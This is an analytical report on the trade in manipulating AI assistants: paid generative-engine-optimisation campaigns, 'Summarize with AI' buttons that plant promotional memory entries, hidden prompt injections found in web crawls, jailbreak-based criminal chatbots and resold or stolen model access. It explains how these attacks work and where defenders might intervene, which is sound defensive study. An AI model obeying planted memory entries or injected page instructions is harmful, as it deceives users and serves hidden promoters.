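# Commercial supply chains for manipulating AI assistants and where to intervene

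## What is sold, to whom, and why it pays

An AI assistant is a language model (a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives) that a company has deployed to answer questions or act for a user. Assistants such as ChatGPT and China's Doubao look up web pages before they answer, and many keep notes from past conversations. People ask them which blood-pressure monitor to buy or which freight company to hire, so a place in the answer is worth money, and a trade has grown up to sell it. Loosely speaking, the same trade also sells chatbots that produce what mainstream assistants refuse, and cheap access to commercial models without their owners' consent. Some of the sellers rent ordinary offices. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a building in Beijing's Haidian district, who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants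 sell Chinese customers access to Claude, the American company Anthropic's model.

### How an assistant comes to follow the wrong text

When a user makes a request, the assistant's software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the request, any pages or emails the software has fetched, and any stored notes about the user. The model receives all of this as one run of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, until the answer is complete. Nothing in that process marks which text is an instruction and which is only material to read, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, which the model may follow.

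Security researchers use the term prompt injection for placing instructions in material a model reads so that the model serves someone other than its user. As OpenAI points out, early chatbots involved one person and one model, but a conversation now may include content from many sources, any of which can carry a third party's instructions. Databases had a related flaw in the 1990s, which programmers fixed with queries that force the database engine to treat user input as data, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C doubts that they ever will.

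A single successful manipulation can affect later conversations because assistants store and reuse preferences and explicit rules ("always respond formally"). Microsoft found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant entries in this memory, a practice it named AI recommendation poisoning. According to Microsoft, the assistant treats a planted entry as the user's own wish.

An outsider can also sway an assistant's answer without giving it any instruction, by changing what it finds when it searches. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools working on the English-language web cited it within a week, but the method failed for most of the other topics the researchers tried. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy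 of Information and Communications Technology, said in Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), that the seller changes what the model reads rather than the model itself, and that a claim repeated many times in tidy formats looks like a consensus.

### Three products and their buyers

Of the products sold, influence over answers is the one that deceives someone outside the sale. A company pays to have other people's AI assistants recommend it. Sellers usually call the work generative engine optimisation (GEO), which ranges from honest editing of a company's website to fabricated reviews and invented experts. Wang Dingtao, an industry figure, told Beijing Youth Daily that the most eager buyers in China are small, new and second-tier brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms and that a model would seldom mention otherwise. Companies selling health devices and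 cosmetics also buy these services, because margins are high and product standards are loose.

In *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, Gu Nian (古廿, 2026) found packages priced from 9.9 yuan, less than two dollars, to several thousand yuan. One logistics firm became interested after a customer asking for a quote said they had found it by asking an AI. Gu Nian also cites Pew Research Center research in which Google users clicked an ordinary search link 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did. A small firm losing website traffic for that reason has a fairly rational motive to buy a package, even if it probably won't work.

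Unrestricted chatbot services sell to people who know what they are getting, or think they do. The seller either jailbreaks a commercial model, using input that gets it to produce what its safeguards forbid, or runs an open model, which anyone can download and alter. The harm falls on the people the customer then targets. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models on three underground forums. About five in eight promoted finished applications, for uses from erotic role-play to malicious code. The rest included posts in which skilled users explained how to build your own. The sample is small, but it suggests a ceiling on prices, since some customers can build their own instead of buying.

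Unauthorised model access differs from the other goods because the customer's requests may be innocent. Software normally connects to a commercial model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. An access reseller passes customers' requests through its own keys or accounts without the provider's authorisation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services used in the experiments of 187 academic papers. Most of the researchers who used them worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell, and also faced high prices and payment barriers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes the servers that hide such customers' identities, and *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) treats the whole network as illegal and as something the US government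 can pursue.

The loser here is the provider, which can no longer enforce its regional rules and prices, or the owner of a stolen key, who gets the bill. Running models at a victim's expense, with stolen credentials or on exposed servers, is called LLMjacking. The buyer can also lose, by paying for a famous model and receiving a cheaper one.

Resold access matters to manipulation mainly because other products use it. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen keys. Its operators get their most expensive input for almost nothing, and the provider's records attribute the activity to the victim.

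### From tool maker to customer

Few of these sellers do everything themselves. This division of labour is older than AI assistants. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes it using the example of a spammer who sells replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a merchant, who in turn pays for internet addresses that disguise where the sign-ups come from, people who solve the "prove you are human" puzzles, and phone numbers that receive verification texts. The spammer then posts links, while separate suppliers provide the web address and the server behind it. A sales organisation takes the order, has a bank process the card, and arranges delivery from the manufacturer, and the spammer collects a commission.

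Thomas and colleagues call the handbag sale a profit center because it brings outside money into the trade. They call the account merchant and similar businesses support centers, which live on fees from other criminals. Such specialists lower the barrier to entry by letting newcomers outsource what they cannot do, as van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues argued in 2018.

The trade around AI assistants has the same general shape, in six links:

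- A tool maker writes the software.
- A reseller or agency packages it and finds buyers.
- Accounts and hosting give the seller somewhere to publish or to relay requests.
- Delivery gets the text in front of a model, or the model's output to the buyer.
- A payment service moves the money.
- The customer pays, and may come back.

A GEO agency uses accounts on publishing platforms. An employee of one agency told Beijing Youth Daily that it places articles on paid news sites, which models give more weight, and uses self-publishing accounts on web portals for volume and for material the news sites would reject. The campaign depends on an assistant retrieving these articles. The agency asks the assistant the same questions before and after the campaign, and considers the job done if the brand now appears in the answers.

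Access resale has more layers. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, counts four, from merchants who source raw accounts down to developers who buy cheap usage. One advertised package offered Anthropic credit officially priced at $3,333 for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard writes on the blog of a security vendor, which has an interest in making the problem look large, and the advertisement does not prove that buyers received the credit. Even so, a seller who paid the official rate would lose money at that price, so either the seller's supply costs far less than list price or the customer receives something other than what was advertised.

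The tool makers at the start of the supply chain often charge nothing. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage the free allowances of AI products as a service other software can call, and 93% of them dated from 2026. Eleven of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified run on the same family of open-source software. That shared software is a poor target for defenders, because a seller who loses access to it can download another copy.

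### When a seller stays in business

A seller stays in business as long as its fees exceed what it spends on tools, accounts, hosting and payment processing, plus the expected cost of disruption. That expected cost is the chance of losing a link in its supply chain in a given month multiplied by what the loss would cost, including sales missed while the seller looks for a substitute.

In an invented example, a reseller takes in $10,000 a month and spends $6,500 on everything except disruption, which leaves $3,500. Losing its payment account would cost it $5,000 in total. If that happens one month in four, the expected loss is $1,250 a month, and the business still makes $2,250. If it happens three months in four, the expected loss rises to $3,750, and the business loses $250 a month on average. Replacing a web address costs only $50, so the business would still make money if a defender took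 its address away every week.

In effect, many security measures put a price on abuse. Thomas and colleagues describe the obstacles websites put in the way of automated sign-ups as "in truth financial barriers". Spammers at the time paid $1–2 per thousand CAPTCHA solutions, or at most a fifth of a cent each.

Customers of GEO agencies can hardly check what they have bought, because the same question can get a different answer from a different model or when asked from a different account. Gu Nian complains that agencies promise certain results when they are selling an untested probability, with screenshots as proof. An agency can therefore earn fees for work that has little effect on anyone's assistant. Even if defenders make manipulation fail, they won't reduce an agency's income until its customers notice.

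A street trade illustrates four terms used below. Several stalls outside a football ground each sell counterfeit scarves from a folding table. They all buy from one workshop, the only one nearby that knits the club's colours cheaply.

**Replacement cost** is the money and time a seller needs to replace a lost link in the supply chain. A seller can replace a confiscated table in an afternoon for a few pounds, but might need half the season to find a new workshop.

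A **chokepoint** is a link that many sellers share and cannot replace quickly or cheaply. The workshop is a chokepoint, but the tables are not. The pavement would not be one either, because although all the sellers share it, they could easily move to another nearby.

**Displacement** occurs when sellers or buyers move to another tool, channel or target after an intervention. For example, if a workshop that supplies street stalls is shut, some stallholders will sell phone cases instead or try selling elsewhere.

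**Adversarial pressure** is the number of manipulation attempts that reach deployed models, with each attempt weighted by how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do.

The weighting matters because raw counts are misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources, and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions. Only about 1,500 of those tried to manipulate a reputation. Many of the others came from site owners trying to detect AI crawlers or protect their content from them. In tests on 13 models, compliance never exceeded 8%, and it was around 1% or less when the model received the page with its structure intact.

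### Attack the business or fix the model

Adversarial pressure is the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate and the harm per success, so halving the number of attempts helps as much as halving the success rate. Model developers mostly work on lowering the success rate, and there is a strong argument for limiting their efforts to that.

A fix to a hosted model protects all its users as soon as it ships. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an automated attacker to find injections that worked against its browser agent, trained the agent to resist them, and released the updated agent to all Atlas users. No court order or account closure protects as many people, and OpenAI didn't need anyone else's cooperation. Attackers also copy one another. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions that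 Khodayari and colleagues found, so training against a modest number of patterns covers most of the instructions in use.

The Decoder reported in 2026 that attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, and that in a broader test the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Microsoft says that several manipulations that once worked on its Copilot assistant can no longer be reproduced.

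Thomas and colleagues argued the opposite before any of this existed. They described protecting users and systems as a permanent "fire fight" in which defenders patch, criminals adapt or find whoever has not patched, and nobody goes after the suppliers and banks that make the business possible. Part of that argument is out of date, because it relied on users ignoring warnings and reusing passwords, and a person with a hosted assistant has nothing to patch.

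OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully "solved", and a 2% attack success rate after 15 tries is less reassuring against a seller whose software can try thousands of times. Fabricated reviews contain no hidden command for a model to ignore. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that catching the more developed attacks amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do. Those limits protect a user's files and money, but they do much less for someone who only wanted to know which blood-pressure monitor to buy.

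Better model training does little against the other two products. A resold request looks like any other request, and the abuse is in the account behind it. Training can make a commercial model harder to jailbreak, but a service that runs on a downloaded open model can keep using the old version.

One weakness of going after sellers is that they can move elsewhere. In 2008 network operators cut off McColo, a hosting company that many spammers used to control their networks of infected computers. Spam fell by more than 35%, but over the next five months the spammers moved to other hosts. Thomas and colleagues accept that no intervention will stop such a trade completely, and they call the evidence for lasting effects preliminary. Five months of less spam may still have been worthwhile, depending on what the disconnection cost and how long the spammers would have needed to replace some other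 link, such as the bank that processed their customers' cards.

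## Vendors that sell influence over what assistants recommend

A company that wants AI assistants to favour it can use a free website button to insert a line of text into visitors' assistants. It can also hire an agency to publish large numbers of articles online for assistants to find, which costs anywhere from a trivial sum to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The two products come from different sellers with different suppliers, so a measure that stops one may not affect the other.

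### The free button

Most of what outsiders know about the buttons comes from *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, which Microsoft's security researchers published in February 2026. Over 60 days, they reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts written to plant a promotional entry in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipes. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

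Most large assistants can be opened through a link that fills in a request for the user. To use this technique, a company puts such a link behind a button that offers to summarise its article, and adds an instruction telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In the most extreme cases, the request puts a whole sales pitch, including product features, into the assistant's memory.

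Microsoft's researchers traced the practice to free tools, the best known of which is CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". The method comes from Yesilyurt, a marketer who was losing visitors from Google. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (2025), Yesilyurt gave away a link generator and a plugin for WordPress, the software behind many websites, and offered screenshots of visitor statistics as evidence that the idea worked. Yesilyurt conceded that few readers might click and that the method did not yet work on people with the free version of ChatGPT, but added that nobody else was using it yet. Microsoft reported on the 31 companies about seven months later.

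LLMrefs, which sells software for tracking how often assistants mention a brand, maintains a free, ready-made version of the button. The package, *citemet*, covers eight assistants, and its licence lets anyone copy and alter the code. The tracking software costs $79 a month according to ColdIQ, and LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* advises readers to use it to measure the buttons' effect. The free button therefore advertises a paid product. LLMrefs would lose little if the package disappeared, and users could easily replace it because the code only builds a web address. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names a second free tool, AI Share URL Creator. The same name appears in the web address of Yesilyurt's link generator, so both tools probably originated with one person.

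News of the technique spread through ordinary marketing channels. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, recommended share buttons as a surprisingly easy way to get readers to send a page to an assistant, and the marketing firm NUOPTIMA presented CiteMET to businesses as a remedy for falling traffic. No one involved needed a criminal forum or a supplier that a bank or hosting company would refuse to serve.

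The buttons work only if the assistant accepts the pre-typed request and then saves the entry. A handful of companies control both steps, and a website owner can't replace those companies. But if they changed how the links work, the owner could still put the same request in a page or document and wait for someone's assistant to read it.

Microsoft's researchers counted prompts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether anyone bought something different as a result. They observed that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. The harms they describe, such as a small business ruined by a bad investment, are hypothetical. Their count of 31 companies is a minimum, and the true number could be far higher, because they looked for the buttons in email and most are on web pages.

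Every prompt in the study contained a phrase meant to make the effect last, but this may be because of how the researchers searched. The queries that Microsoft offers its customers look for words such as "remember" and "trusted". If the researchers used similar queries, they would have missed any prompt without such words. Still, 31 companies with reputations to protect had these prompts on their sites or in their emails, which suggests that they saw nothing wrong with them or never read what their plugin had generated.

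### How an agency runs a campaign

Agencies sell the other product, generative engine optimization (GEO). Most follow a similar routine, which they describe openly in their advertising. These descriptions are more reliable evidence of the services agencies offer than of the results they achieve.

An agency starts by choosing which questions to target. People type a few keywords into a search engine but describe their situation to an assistant, such as having oily skin, working outdoors in summer and needing a sunscreen. *别一上来就问报价！选GEO服务商一定要看这五种能力* (2026), a Henan agency's self-promotional article on the news portal China.com (中华网), advises brands to find questions of this kind that influence buyers and that no competitor has covered yet. Before writing anything, a careful agency also asks the main Chinese assistants these questions to see whether they mention the client and which rivals they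 recommend.

The client then supplies company details and selling points, which the agency turns into articles. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?*, which describes the Chinese market in 2025, found that agencies typically placed 40 to 50 pieces before results appeared. Agencies compare the client with other brands because an article that praises only one product looks like an advertisement, and filters often remove it.

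Advertised volumes have since grown. ZBANX's *GEO Service Plans* range from 1,000 to 30,000 articles a month. The target mention rate is at least 15% for one keyword on two assistants in the smallest plan, and at least 50% for ten keywords on six assistants in the largest. The largest plan works out to about 1,000 articles a day, so software presumably writes nearly all of them.

Where vendors place content depends on which assistant the client wants to influence. KrASIA reports that DeepSeek often cites official websites, while Doubao relies on material from Douyin, a video platform with the same owner. China.com's *成都GEO服务商分几种？* (2026), a buyer's guide that praises one agency in Chengdu, gives a similar list and says DeepSeek favours authoritative sites such as China.com, which is presumably why the guide appeared there. Four such articles that China.com ran between June and August 2026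 credit the same outside content supplier, so competing agencies may share a route into news sites.

Some clients do part of the work themselves. Gu Nian describes a removals company whose agency had it register several publishing accounts and post articles regularly. After almost a month, the company still did not appear in any answers. The agency said its technicians were working on it, and the company struggled to get back the several thousand yuan it had paid. This arrangement saves the agency labour, and the accounts look genuine to the platform because they belong to a real removals company.

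Finally, vendors prove delivery, usually with a list of keywords and screenshots of answers that name the client. Chen Mo, who runs an agency, told KrASIA about a client who appeared consistently in the agency's own tests but saw competitors when trying another device. ABKE, another vendor, tells customers that nobody can guarantee a citation in a particular answer.

Screenshots are weak proof even when they are real. Suppose an assistant already names a client in one answer out of 20 without any campaign. An agency that asks the question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer it can screenshot (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Better proof would compare the share of answers that name the client before and after the campaign, using fresh accounts and including some questions the campaign did not target. Even the Henan agency calls a few hand-made screenshots a warning sign.

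None of this would show the client whether sales rose. Liu Xun, who heads the search company Bocha AI, told KrASIA that no agency could answer that question. A model update can also undo a campaign overnight. Chen's firm has cut back its GEO business because it could not manage clients' expectations or show that its work had caused the results.

### What the agencies charge

KrASIA reports that agencies charge from several thousand to 100,000 yuan for a package, usually per keyword or question. The most expensive package costs about ten thousand times as much as the 9.9 yuan offer that Gu Nian found.

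ABKE's *Why do some companies quote 5,000 for GEO while others quote 50,000?* (2026) attributes the price difference to the work included. About 5,000 yuan buys machine-written articles, product descriptions and lists of common questions. For 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, the seller also works on the structure of the client's pages. For 30,000 to 50,000 yuan or more, it reorganises what the client publishes about its whole field and monitors how often assistants mention the client. ABKE is a vendor and has reasons to make cheap offers look bad, but its explanation is plausible and implies that the cheap end of the market sells bulk text.

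ZBANX adds a surcharge of 50% to 100% for what it calls high-compliance industries, such as finance, health, cosmetic treatment, education and legal services. Bad advice does the most damage in these fields, and their advertising rules tend to be strict. If the surcharge covers the seller's extra risk and trouble, it is a rare example of rules raising the price of influence.

Western companies mostly sell subscriptions that track what assistants say about a brand. Detailed's *July 2026* (2026) lists the cheapest plan from Profound, a New York rival of LLMrefs, at $99 a month. That plan checks only ChatGPT, and the next one costs $399. Investors put $35 million into Profound in August 2025. Gu Nian lists Mars, Colgate and Procter & Gamble among the customers of Azoma, a similar company. This tracking deceives nobody, but a dishonest agency needs the same information to know which of its articles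 changed what assistants say.

The size of the Chinese market is uncertain. *AI搜索优化服务商哪家好* (2026), a promotional article on China.com, cites the research firm Analysys's estimates of 250 million yuan in 2025 and about 3 billion in 2026. *2026年十家GEO优化公司解析* (2026), published by Xingsha Times (星沙时报), gives a figure of 28.6 billion, more than nine times the Analysys estimate for 2026, and attributes it to a government research academy. Both articles steer readers towards GEO firms.

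The same Xingsha Times article gives the ten largest firms less than 22% of the market. That figure is no more trustworthy than the other, but it fits what people in the trade describe. In 2025, Yuan Yong, marketing director at a consultancy, gave KrASIA an estimate of at least 500 and perhaps 1,000 new providers, many of them former search-marketing or public-relations firms. These firms already had writers and media contacts, so if a few large agencies were closed, hundreds of others could take over their clients. Demand has also continued despite bad publicity. In November 2026, eight months after a television broadcast on 15 March exposed the practice, Southcn (南方网) was still offering a guide to GEO vendors, *2026年GEO服务商分层核验报告* (2026).

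### Peptide sellers on Reddit

A promoter can also skip news sites and post in a forum that assistants already read. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Companies market some peptides for uses that no regulator has approved. The moderators said sellers were posting disguised promotion because AI search engines increasingly draw their answers from Reddit.

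The evidence is the moderators' judgement. They deal with the posts every day, but they did not show that any chatbot's answer had changed. They also blamed a general surge in interest in peptides and in machine-written posts. Nothing is known about what the sellers paid or whether they hired anyone.

Unpaid volunteers had to police this kind of promotion, and the ban left members with one less place to ask honest questions about hormone therapy, while the sellers lost only one of the site's many forums. Planted health recommendations can also physically hurt people, so a modest number of these posts may matter more than thousands of articles about freight companies.

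### Where honest work ends

Some GEO work clearly helps people who ask assistants for recommendations. KrASIA mentions a restaurant with no online presence that quickly became more visible after it built a website and posted decent content. At the other extreme, Gu Nian describes an agency that claimed a logistics firm was celebrating its tenth anniversary and had a factory of more than 200 square metres, though the firm dated from 2024 and had no such factory. *AI搜索时代的品牌新战场* (2026), another China.com article, also lists invented experts and false stories about competitors among the common tricks.

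That article is itself a harder case. It warns against fabricated authority and says it will introduce three representative companies, but it describes only one, in flattering detail. Every fact in it may be true, but if the company paid for it, readers are mistaken about whose view it presents, and so is an assistant that treats it as a news portal's independent view.

Volume raises a similar problem. Suppose an agency publishes a thousand accurate articles that all repeat one claim about a blood-pressure monitor. The assistant finds what look like a thousand separate sources, though they all come from one agency. A rule requiring publishers to disclose who paid for the articles would cover this campaign, even though a rule against false statements would not.

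These buttons can be honest or manipulative. *SureShare AI*, a WordPress plugin, adds a button that asks an assistant to summarise an article and cite it as the source. The plugin's description doesn't mention memory, and a visitor who clicks gets roughly what the button promised, so this seems honest. But the site's owner can edit the request, and one added sentence would turn it into the kind of manipulative request Microsoft found. Banning the plugin would hurt many harmless sites, so a defender would do better to check the text in the link.

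Yesilyurt argues that all websites feed language models anyway, and that the buttons merely let a publisher guide how its work is first presented to an assistant. This defence is weak because the label is misleading. A visitor who clicks "summarise" has not asked the assistant to trust the publisher from then on. A label that disclosed this would deceive nobody, but hardly anyone would click the button.

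In April 2026 nearly 40 Chinese media outlets, trade bodies, universities and technology companies signed an initiative against planted falsehoods and low-quality content, according to Gu Nian. The company that the China.com article praises had helped to draft a similar standard, and the article presents this as a reason to hire it.

### Hidden commands in web pages

An agency's article influences a model by looking like evidence. Some websites instead hide commands in their pages, and Khodayari and colleagues counted these cases.

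The researchers took 1.2 billion web addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The addresses covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, many of which tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They found further examples through two search engines for internet-connected machines. A partly manual review confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches. The rest were mostly pages about prompt injection, such as tutorials and news stories. Within Common Crawl, the confirmed cases were on 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000.

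Most of the prompts had nothing to do with selling. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to make a model produce garbage or otherwise break down. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 to expose bots, for example by getting an AI that fills in job applications to reveal that it is an AI. (One prompt can belong to several groups.) The 1,521 meant to manipulate a reputation were spread over 139 hosts, with 541 on a single host. Job applicants wrote 48 prompts to sway screening software in their favor.

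The researchers sampled 100 prompts and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models obeyed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate peaked at 8% for small models reading pages stripped to plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Other models obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of runs on the same text.

The models hardly ever obeyed the prompts when they received a page in its raw form, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error because the page was too long for some models. Those errors don't show that the models resisted the prompts. The 100 prompts also came from all the groups, so 8% is not the chance that a promotional prompt works. Separate experiments tested planted content that contains no commands.

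Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections by keyword. Their search would have missed most of the memory prompts Microsoft documented, which politely ask an assistant to remember a company and do not tell it to disregard anything. It would also have missed commands in Chinese, and pages that show a command only to AI visitors. They call their count a lower bound for this reason. Their finding that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task is largely a result of the phrases they searched for.

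The same caution applies to the 54 templates behind 95% of the cases. An investigator can learn almost nothing from them about how many sellers there are or where to find them, because the data suggest that the templates spread by copying rather than from a few vendors. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, perhaps because people passed it around or because some shared server software adds it automatically. Another accounted for all 541 reputation prompts on that single host. Khodayari and colleagues found no sign of coordination.

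Hidden commands often stay on a page for at least a year. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had the injection then, so their owners only had to add it once. Hidden commands may also be getting more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Still, 139 hosts is few compared with the hundreds of agencies Yuan described. The two counts measure different things, but they suggest that most paid influence now comes from ordinary-looking articles, which a search for hidden commands won't find.

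### Who supplies each link

Less is known about payment than about any other link in the supply chain. Most GEO agencies appear to be registered companies that sell to other companies, so they can presumably accept bank transfers and app payments like other consultancies. A bank would have little reason to refuse them unless a regulator or court had first found their work unlawful.

| Link | Who supplies it | What is known of the price |
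|---|---|---|
| Memory-planting buttons | Yesilyurt, LLMrefs and other plugin writers | Free |
| Tracking of brand mentions | LLMrefs, Profound and similar firms | $79 a month for LLMrefs (ColdIQ); $99 or $399 for Profound's lower plans (Detailed) |
| Agency campaign | Hundreds of agencies, many from search marketing or public relations | From 9.9 yuan (Gu Nian) to 100,000 yuan per keyword or question (KrASIA) |
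| Articles | The agency, probably with a language model | Part of the agency's fee; 1,000 to 30,000 a month in ZBANX's plans |
| Publishing accounts | The agency, or the client in its own name | No reported price |
| Placement on news sites | Portals, local media and the suppliers that feed them | ZBANX deducts the actual cost; no reported rate |
| Delivery to the user | Assistants that search the web, accept pre-typed requests and save memories | Free to the seller |
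| Payment | Probably ordinary banks and payment apps | No reported fee |

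## Sellers of unrestricted chatbots and unauthorised model access

Unlike GEO agencies, which mostly advertise under a company name, sellers of unrestricted chatbots and unauthorised model access tend to use aliases. Many depend on accounts that a model provider could close at any time. Anyone who builds an unrestricted chatbot on a commercial model needs a steady supply of accounts or keys, which access resellers sell. Resellers also serve people who only want help with their code.

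### Fourteen chatbots in 2023

By April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, sellers were advertising chatbots for criminals. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering late November 2022 to October 2023. They searched the listings for 145 terms related to language models, checked the results by hand, and found 25 relevant listings from 14 services. The study's 212 samples consisted of these 14 services and 198 free public projects, so free tools outnumbered paid services by about 14 to one.

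Eight of the services charged a monthly fee, from about $65 to $199. Two charged by the message, and the cheaper of them charged 78 cents for 50 messages. The other four charged a one-time fee, which was $10 for one, $150 for another, and payable in a forum's own tokens for the other two. Lin and colleagues compared these prices with the $399 that a traditional malware vendor charged.

Most of the identified models came from OpenAI. Two services ran on GPT-3.5 and two on older OpenAI models. Another used a freely downloadable version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed. These sellers had not built their own models, and their customers were mostly paying for a set of instructions and a website connected to someone else's model.

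One service, WormGPT, had revenue of more than $28,000 in two months, or roughly 230 monthly payments at its listed price of €109. Its costs are not known outside the business. Some customers may have received nothing. Lin and colleagues paid WormGPT and two other services in cryptocurrency and never got access, and buyers on underground forums reported the same problem. The revenue is therefore good evidence of demand but poor evidence of harm, since customers who never got access couldn't use the chatbot against anyone.

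Lin and colleagues obtained nine working services, two as free trial copies and seven by paying. Some produced working malicious code that common virus scanners missed. One seller kept its trial copy on Poe, Quora's public chatbot platform, which had not acted against it when the researchers stopped monitoring in March 2024.

### What the chatbots run on now

The trade has since become more varied. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), Google's security research team, described a maturing underground market in which a single tool might help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. Sellers also make bigger claims about their products. For example, the seller of Xanthorox advertises its own model, but the February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* traced the service to jailbroken commercial models.

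Sellers benefit from making that claim because customers will probably pay more for a model they believe they can't get elsewhere, and because it hides the seller's dependence on its suppliers. If the providers behind Xanthorox close its accounts, it has nothing to sell until it finds replacements. A reseller with a large pool of accounts can solve that problem, and also puts another layer between the chatbot's operator and the provider. The network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 combined the two trades by using stolen customer credentials to sell access to Microsoft's AI services with the safeguards disabled.

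A service that runs on an open model doesn't need commercial accounts, but it does need expensive computing power, which can also be stolen. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's team, told the Financial Times that some criminal and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). Hultquist was describing groups that run models for their own use, but a chatbot seller could cut its costs the same way. It could also rent servers legally, since the model itself is free.

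ReliaQuest, a security company, sees criminals spending less money on dedicated models and putting more effort into jailbreaking mainstream ones or switching to uncensored open ones. Criminal forums offer jailbreak prompts, discounted premium accounts, subscriptions to unrestricted chatbots and free lists of uncensored models, so customers can get each separately, often from the same forum.

That probably limits what a chatbot seller can charge. Comparable price lists for 2025 and 2026 are scarce, but the price of the main alternative is known. A top subscription to ChatGPT or Claude officially costs up to $200 a month, and Google's researchers found access to such models on dark-web markets at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 subscription to $6. A chatbot at 2023 monthly prices would cost 11 to 33 times as much, so buyers would have to be paying extra for convenience or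 be unaware of the alternative.

Many criminals don't need an unrestricted chatbot. In eSentire's *Hackers Are Celebrating Holidays Big This Year*, Alexander Feick of the security firm says that a lot of hacking crews buy AI accounts simply to use mainstream language models as tools. A fair amount of criminal work, such as translating a message or fixing a program, involves requests that look harmless. Access resellers therefore compete with sellers of unrestricted chatbots for some customers, while also supplying the models that some of those chatbots run on.

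Cutting off stolen access would have a limited effect. It would raise costs for services like Xanthorox, but some of their customers would move to chatbots built on open models. Those chatbots might be less capable, which would be some benefit, but no one has counted how many current services rely on stolen access and how many on open models.

### How a reseller builds up its stock

A reseller first has to get access for much less than the official price, and companies give away some of the cheapest access to attract customers. Willison (2026), summarising Lenhard's investigation of Chinese resellers, lists ways to get cheap access, including free trials, customer-support bots that answer any question, stolen payment cards and charges that the buyer later disputes.

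Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that has built a business on free offers and openly explained its prices to customers. Amazon's cloud division gives new accounts $100 in credit, which they can spend on Anthropic's models. The reseller gathers these accounts and charges 5% to 15% of the official price. Its website accidentally exposed a count of 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells login and identity products, including protection against fake sign-ups.

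This business is fragile. A reseller charging 10% of the official price takes in $10 from an account with $100 of credit, or $5 if Amazon closes the average account with half the credit unused. That has to cover creating or buying the account, running the website and the reseller's own time. Larger credit grants leave more room for profit. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, and a second reseller told customers that its discounts came from start-up credit.

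Creating accounts one at a time is slow, so some groups try to automate it. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group had tried to use a publicly available program that registers premium AI accounts, handles the puzzles and text-message checks, and immediately cancels the accounts. Okta also recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for one company's AI video service from 251 internet addresses. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, says this took a month, but Okta's earlier post gives dates three years apart, probably because of a typing error in the year. The number of attempts that succeeded is unknown.

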